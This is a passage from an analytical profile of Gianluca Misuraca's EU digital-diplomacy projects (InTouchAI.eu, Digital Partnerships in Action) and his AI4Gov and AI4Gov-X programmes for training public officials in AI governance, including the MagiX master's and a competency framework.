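A partner country would have to do very different things to satisfy each of the three meanings. Almost any government could endorse the third. A country with voluntary guidelines on privacy and human oversight could claim to satisfy the second. The first, taken literally, is an EU law, and a government could satisfy it only by passing something similar. If a minister from Tokyo and a Commissioner from Brussels both sign a text on human-centric AI, the minister may have agreed to a general aim while the Commissioner hopes for matching legislation. The term's looseness helps diplomats start a conversation,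 but it also means that a shared commitment to human-centric AI is weak evidence that governments agree on policy.

Misuraca said in Paris that technologies "should serve humans, not the other way around", and that the EU's values and principles expressed this idea. Governments usually conduct diplomacy over technology with each other and, increasingly, with large technology companies. Misuraca argued that civil society, activists and the public also had a role, and called for "multi-track diplomacy", in which such groups work alongside the official talks. The project would therefore support official debates and try to influence public discussion, in the EU and elsewhere.

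There is a good case for this, since people who live with an AI system may know about harms that negotiators have overlooked, and a government is more likely to keep rules that its own public wants. But the project's public events were mostly panels of experts and officials. Influencing public discussion is also different from giving the public a say, and the accounts of these events do not show how an objection from, for example, an Indian civil rights group could have changed the EU's position.

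### Exporting EU rules

Outreach of this kind invites the suspicion that the EU is exporting its own rules under the appealing but vague label "human-centric". In *The EU needs a clear pitch for its human-centric approach*, published by the think tank ECDPM, policy analyst Sabine Muscat argues that European officials struggle to explain how the term differs from the "people-centred" development that China promotes. She says that China's term puts collective social and economic progress ahead of individual civil and political rights, but that the EU has not made this contrast clear outside Brussels. Partner countries may therefore hear "empty slogans", or think that the EU is offering them civil liberties in place of development. Muscat wants the EU to make its case better by treating "human-centric" as a basket of principles, such as inclusion, participation and environmental sustainability,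 and giving officials practical guidance on applying them. She writes about EU digital policy in general and does not discuss InTouchAI.eu.

European politicians have given some support to the suspicion about exporting rules. BusinessWorld's *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, a Reuters story from July 2023, quotes Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, who wanted EU regulation "copied, applicable and mirrored" abroad, as had happened with data protection. The EU and its member states had sent officials to at least ten Asian countries. Seven people close to the talks described the response as lukewarm. Singapore preferred to see how the technology developed first, Japan leaned towards softer rules, and a South Korean official said the country was more interested in the G7's work. The ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian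 nations, later agreed on voluntary guidelines that the German broadcaster DW described as light-touch.

Misuraca's remarks in Paris come closest to a reply from the project. He said people often associated its work with the AI Act, but the law was only one part of an EU strategy that also included a plan agreed with all the member states. He spoke of working with like-minded countries to find compromises. Sioli made the related point that the EU's approach was in line with UNESCO and OECD recommendations.

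This answers part of the objection, since the EU's policy went beyond the AI Act and a partner could discuss research or standards without copying the law. But according to GFA Consulting Group, the EU's approach "should become a reference at the global level", and one of the project's three objectives was to help other countries adopt suitable policies. Spreading European rules was therefore at least part of the purpose. Governments could decline, and the reaction in Asia suggests that several did, so it is hard to call the outreach an imposition or to credit it with much influence there by early 2024.

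No independent evaluation of InTouchAI.eu appears to have been published. The accounts of its results come from the project itself and from firms that the Commission paid to carry it out. Misuraca's earlier research network, LOG-IN Africa, did have an outside evaluator. An evaluator for InTouchAI.eu could have asked officials in Tokyo or Ottawa whether they had used anything the team produced.

### Digital Partnerships in Action and the 2025 strategy

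In June 2023, while still leading InTouchAI.eu, Misuraca became team leader of Digital Partnerships in Action. The project supports the EU's digital partnerships (agreements to cooperate on technology and digital trade) with Japan, South Korea and Singapore. As with InTouchAI.eu, the FPI manages the project and outside contractors do the work. One contractor is the Polish consultancy EPRD, which announced its role in *Digital Partnerships in Action* (2023).

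The project's scope is wider than AI. EPRD describes the aim as "alignment and convergence" across the digital economy, to make trade and business links easier and to support a human-centric digital transformation. According to Agence Europe's *Digital diplomacy, EU countries determined to advance a human-centric approach to technology*, EU foreign ministers similarly agreed in June 2023 that digital partnerships should help build consensus around EU positions.

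It is unclear whether the project is still running. According to ICEGOV's 2026 profile, Misuraca "has been leading" it, which could describe a current job or a finished one, and EPRD gives no end date. The partnerships continue, and the European Commission's *Digital Partnerships* page now includes a fourth, with Canada. *Shared Gains, Secure Links* (Marcus and Kizilhan, 2026) finds the EU's digital cooperation with Asia fragmented, with EU institutions, member states and others pursuing interests that overlap but often conflict. Misuraca's project is a small part of the system being assessed, but the finding points to a limit on what any support team can do, since it cannot give partner countries a clear European position if the Europeans have not agreed on one.

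EU priorities have also changed since InTouchAI.eu began. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a partial turn from regulation towards innovation, under pressure from American and Chinese investment in AI. *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025), written by the European Commission with the EU's foreign policy chief, reflects the same change. Its first objective is to make European technology more competitive, its second is security, and its third is global rules and standards, where the human-centric approach now appears. The EU will keep promoting trustworthy AI, but it also plans a "Tech Business Offer", a package of European products and services for partner countries that includes AI, software and secure networks, and a larger role for companies in the digital partnerships.

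At the São Paulo meeting of July 2025, for example, participants still discussed AI laws and data protection, but they also worked on a shared network of supercomputers for Europe and Latin America. According to the EEAS, the network's initial budget is €3 million, about half a million more than the entire InTouchAI.eu contract.

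## Politecnico di Milano and the training of public officials in AI

Misuraca went back to teaching while he was leading InTouchAI.eu. He had run an executive master in e-governance at EPFL, and in September 2021 he became executive director of AI4Gov, a master's on AI in public services. Since January 2025 he has been scientific director of AI4Gov-X, a much larger training programme. Politecnico di Milano, where he is affiliated with the Department of Design, is a leading partner in both.

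### Why a design department works on government

Misuraca's link with the department goes back at least to February 2020, when its staff helped run the AI Watch workshop in Brussels. He then won a research post there through a competition on bringing design into public sector organisations. He lists the post in his CV as senior visiting researcher on AI and democracy, from March 2021 to February 2023, using design and foresight methods. The day after it ended, he began coordinating the scientific committee of ORBIS, an EU research project on deliberative democracy. ICEGOV's 2026 profile of him still gives the department as his affiliation, but no job title.

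Service designers plan a service around the people who use it and work in it. They study what those people do, define the problem, sketch several solutions and test a rough version before anyone pays for the full one. In Poland, a designer who had watched labour office clerks test the program that sorted unemployed people would probably have noticed that the clerks seldom felt able to overrule it. Foresight covers the longer term, including how a later government might use or misuse the same system.

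Neither method can determine whether a system is lawful, and the people who attend a design workshop may not be those who struggle most with the service.

### The AI4Gov master's

Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and Politecnico di Milano lead the AI4Gov master's and award a joint degree. The other two universities involved are Tallinn University of Technology and Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg. The master's is separate from the Horizon Europe research project of the same name. The EU supported it through the Connecting Europe Facility from the 2021/22 to the 2023/24 academic year, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Master on AI for Public Services (AI4Gov)*. Misuraca was the programme's executive director until 2024 and now heads its scientific committee.

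The course trains what Politecnico di Milano's *Master on AI for public services (AI4Gov)* calls "functional specialists". These are people who may not be programmers but understand AI well enough to plan, buy and evaluate a system for a public service. OEG-UPM's *Master's Program*, the course website for 2023–24, lists as intended students both staff of public institutions and professionals from any discipline who want to work on AI there. The course also aims to teach them "innovative procurement", which Misuraca and van Noordt had recommended to governments in 2020.

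POLI.design's *Artificial Intelligence for Public Services* describes the sixth edition, due to start in October 2026. Students take four taught modules: an introduction to AI in the public sector (9 hours), AI techniques (21 hours), service design (30 hours), and ethics and law (15 hours). They then spend 341 hours on four projects, on themes such as public procurement and citizen participation, before a final project.

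AI4Gov has up to 40 places per edition. AI4Gov-X's *Accelerating AI in Europe's public sector* credits it with training over 120 students and winning the European Digital Skills Award in 2023. The student figure is plausible for a course of this size, but it comes from the successor project and does not separate graduates from people who enrolled, or show what they went on to do in government.

### AI4Gov-X: money and partners

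AI4Gov-X (AI4Gov Accelerate) runs from 1 February 2025 to 31 January 2029, according to *AI4Gov-X*, the project record of the Austrian funding agency FFG. The project's main product is a new online master's. The partners also plan short courses, a platform for sharing teaching materials, and a "sandbox" in which students can test AI systems without using live government data.

Misuraca's biography on the ICEGOV site calls the project a €20 million initiative. *AI4GovAccelerate*, from EFRI, the economics faculty of the University of Rijeka and a project partner, puts the total value at €19.6 million. That is nearly eight times the value of the InTouchAI.eu contract, but not all of it is EU money. The Digital Europe Programme's *Advanced Digital Skills* (2023), apparently the call under which the project won its grant, offered up to €10 million per project and covered half the cost. The EU's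 share is therefore probably about €9.8 million, with the partners and national funders such as the FFG providing the rest.

The consortium has 38 beneficiaries and four associated partners from 21 countries. POLI.design, a training company linked to Politecnico di Milano, coordinates it. Most of the larger members are universities, including Delft, Leuven and Bologna. Think tanks, companies and schools of public administration also take part. Misuraca has ties to several partners besides the Politecnico. For example, he lists Inspiring Futures Europe as an affiliation in his 2025 papers, has advised Re-Imagine Europa, and held a research post at the university in Krems.

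### From the planned master's to MagiX

The new master's, MagiX, has a target of 800 students over the life of the project, according to the European Public Law Organization, another partner (EPLO, 2026). FARI, a partner in Brussels, adds a target of more than 2,200 people in other training. Both targets are ambitious compared with the call, which required at least 150 students in degree programmes and aimed for another 150 in separate modules.

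MagiX and the older master's now run at the same time, and each awards 60 ECTS credits, equivalent to a year of full-time study. The details below come from POLI.design's announcements for each programme.

| | AI4Gov, sixth edition | MagiX, first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9 October 2026 – 30 November 2027 | 30 November 2026 – 30 April 2028 |
| Places | 40 | 300 |
| Fee | €12,000 | €3,000 |
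| Teaching | Online classes, with events in Milan and Madrid | Online, mostly in the student's own time |

Half of the MagiX credits come from a compulsory core and a quarter from one of six specialist tracks. The rest come from a thesis and activities such as workshops and internships. A civil servant with a full-time job and a small training budget could manage MagiX much more easily than AI4Gov. But students who work alone can fall behind more easily, and under the call, at least 80% of them are expected to finish on time.

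The target of 800 looks difficult to reach. The project plans two yearly editions, and the first has at most 300 places, so the second would need at least 500. If the second starts in late 2027 and takes as long as the first, it will end after the project does. The call allows this because it requires only that a second cycle begin before the project ends, but some of the 800 would still be studying when the funding stops.

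The opening slipped by about a month. Re-Imagine Europa's *From AI ambition to public-sector capacity* gave an application deadline of 1 October 2026 and a start date of 1 November. By late November, POLI.design's *Artificial Intelligence, Governance Innovation and Digital Transformation* gave the start date as 30 November, just within the promised autumn of 2026. As of early December, neither POLI.design nor the project appears to have announced that teaching had begun or how many students had enrolled.

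The plan for joint accreditation may have changed too. The University for Continuing Education Krems' *Efficient administration through AI* (February 2026) described a master's that several universities would run together, leading to a joint degree. MagiX's *Master in AI Governance & Digital Transformation* presents the course as a specialising master that Politecnico di Milano delivers with 15 partner institutions, and does not promise a joint degree. The call did not require one, and it is simpler for a single university to award the degree because each country has its own rules for approving degrees.

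The short courses are meant for people who need less than a master's, and lead to micro-credentials, which are certificates for a small, defined piece of learning. Krems also hosts an annual week-long summer school, where participants bring a problem from their own office and leave with a prototype. The project will refund up to half the cost of approved extracurricular activities, to a maximum of €5,000.

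### The competency framework

Before designing the master's, the partners had to decide what an official working with AI needs to know. Misuraca presented a first answer at the EGOV conference in Krems, held from 31 August to 4 September 2025. Misuraca, Feijóo and colleagues, in *Building AI and Digital Governance Transformation Capacity in the EU and beyond*, divide competences into three kinds:

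- **Know-why** covers what they call meta-competences, such as judging whether a use of AI is worthwhile at all.
- **Know-how** covers governance, such as getting the right departments to work together.
- **Know-what** covers operational tasks.

They then group the competences into five functional profiles, each for one kind of government work: technical work, law and policy, designing services with public participation, managing digital programmes, and foresight. Ethics, transparency and accountability apply to all five.

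The two-page paper does not list the competences in each profile, but an invented case shows how a profile might work. Suppose a city asks an official with the service design profile to improve an online system that allocates nursery places. With know-why, she can ask whether a score is a fair way to share out scarce places. With know-how, she can bring parents, nursery heads and lawyers together to agree on the criteria. She uses know-what, the practical part, to build a trial version of the form and check that parents with poor digital skills can complete it. The shared ethical layer means that a family without a place can find out why. She needs to know enough about the algorithm to question the colleague who writes it, but she doesn't have to write it herself.

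The 90-minute conference session was the first of several meant to test the framework. For 35 minutes, participants were to judge anonymously whether the five profiles were clear, complete and distinct, and vote on what most needed revision. They would then spend 25 minutes in groups, about five per profile, marking individual competences as relevant, unclear or missing and putting dots beside the most important. A session like this can reveal confusing labels and obvious gaps, but not whether officials with these competences govern AI any better. Misuraca and colleagues nevertheless expected it to produce evidence of the framework's "validity".

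Misuraca also did much of the groundwork for the paper. For "institutional references" it cites an unpublished report he wrote for UNESCO, and for academic work it cites an article on which he is first author. According to his CV, he has advised UNESCO on digital governance and on training for public managers since January 2023, and joined a Council of Europe expert group on AI and education in May 2023.

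AI4Gov-X reports that its team had compared more than 70 existing programmes by July 2025, before the conference. In September and October the team searched 13,940 entries in ESCO, the EU's classification of skills and occupations. It also drew on workshops in Krems and Brussels and on interviews with 11 AI4Gov alumni and public sector professionals. Six experts reviewed the result in December 2025. The framework behind MagiX now has three domains (digital governance, AI and data, and human-centric design), with 16 core and 18 specialist competences. It is no longer organised by the five profiles. Foresight, which had its own profile, is now part of the digital transformation track. The team does not explain whether the workshops prompted these changes.

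*Institutional, pedagogical and strategic landscape of AI4Gov-X* (Misuraca, Nicolosi and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate survey of what the partner institutions could already teach, with 40 replies from 36 institutions. Courses that combine law, ethics and technology were scarce. Most training was academic, with little for working civil servants and lawyers, and western Europe was better served than the east. Some institutions also lacked access to datasets, case studies and commercial learning platforms, which could prevent them from helping to write the courses. The published summary gives no figures for these gaps, and it describes what universities offer rather than what officials can do.

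### Skills as the main barrier

At EPLO's round table in Greece in early 2026, Misuraca said that a lack of skills was still the main barrier to governing AI effectively. His earlier work offers some support for this, since fewer than half of the governments that answered the AI Watch questionnaire trained their civil servants in AI. As the director of a training programme, he has a reason to stress skills, but he could still be right.

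*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, a JRC study by Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026), used interviews, case studies and earlier research to examine how civil servants use AI that produces text, images or code. Many were already using commercial tools to draft, summarise and analyse documents, often without any formal arrangement. Mikalef and colleagues call this "shadow AI", in which employees switch between official and outside tools as convenient. Training could teach a caseworker not to paste a citizen's file into a public chatbot, but if her office has no secure alternative, she must either do without the tool or break the rule.

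Mikalef and colleagues treat skills as one of several conditions. Administrations also need secure and usable tools, good data and infrastructure, clear governance, and ways to experiment and monitor the results. How much they need depends on how they use AI. Help with routine drafting requires far less reorganisation than AI that contributes to the office's judgements. The study does not rank the conditions, so it cannot show that Misuraca is wrong to put skills first. But it groups its recommendations under three headings (infrastructure, governance and readiness, and public value), none of which is specifically about skills. The research team was hardly hostile to his approach, since one member, Rony Medaglia, had written with him on AI competences in 2025.

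Misuraca could reply that organisational problems are partly problems of skill, because somebody has to know how to assign responsibilities, write a contract or set up a secure system. His framework includes such abilities. If "skills" covers all of that, he and the JRC largely agree, but the claim becomes hard to test because almost any failure would count as a lack of skill. If it means what individual officials know, the claim is too strong, since the Polish clerks needed more time and less fear of their managers, which a course would not have given them. Even the project's partners in Krems say many AI projects fail because of weak governance, unclear responsibilities or a lack of trust.

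The AI4Gov alumni could help to settle the matter. They have had the training, so if something still prevents them from using AI well at work, it is probably not a lack of training. The project interviewed some of them in 2025, but those interviews were about the framework.
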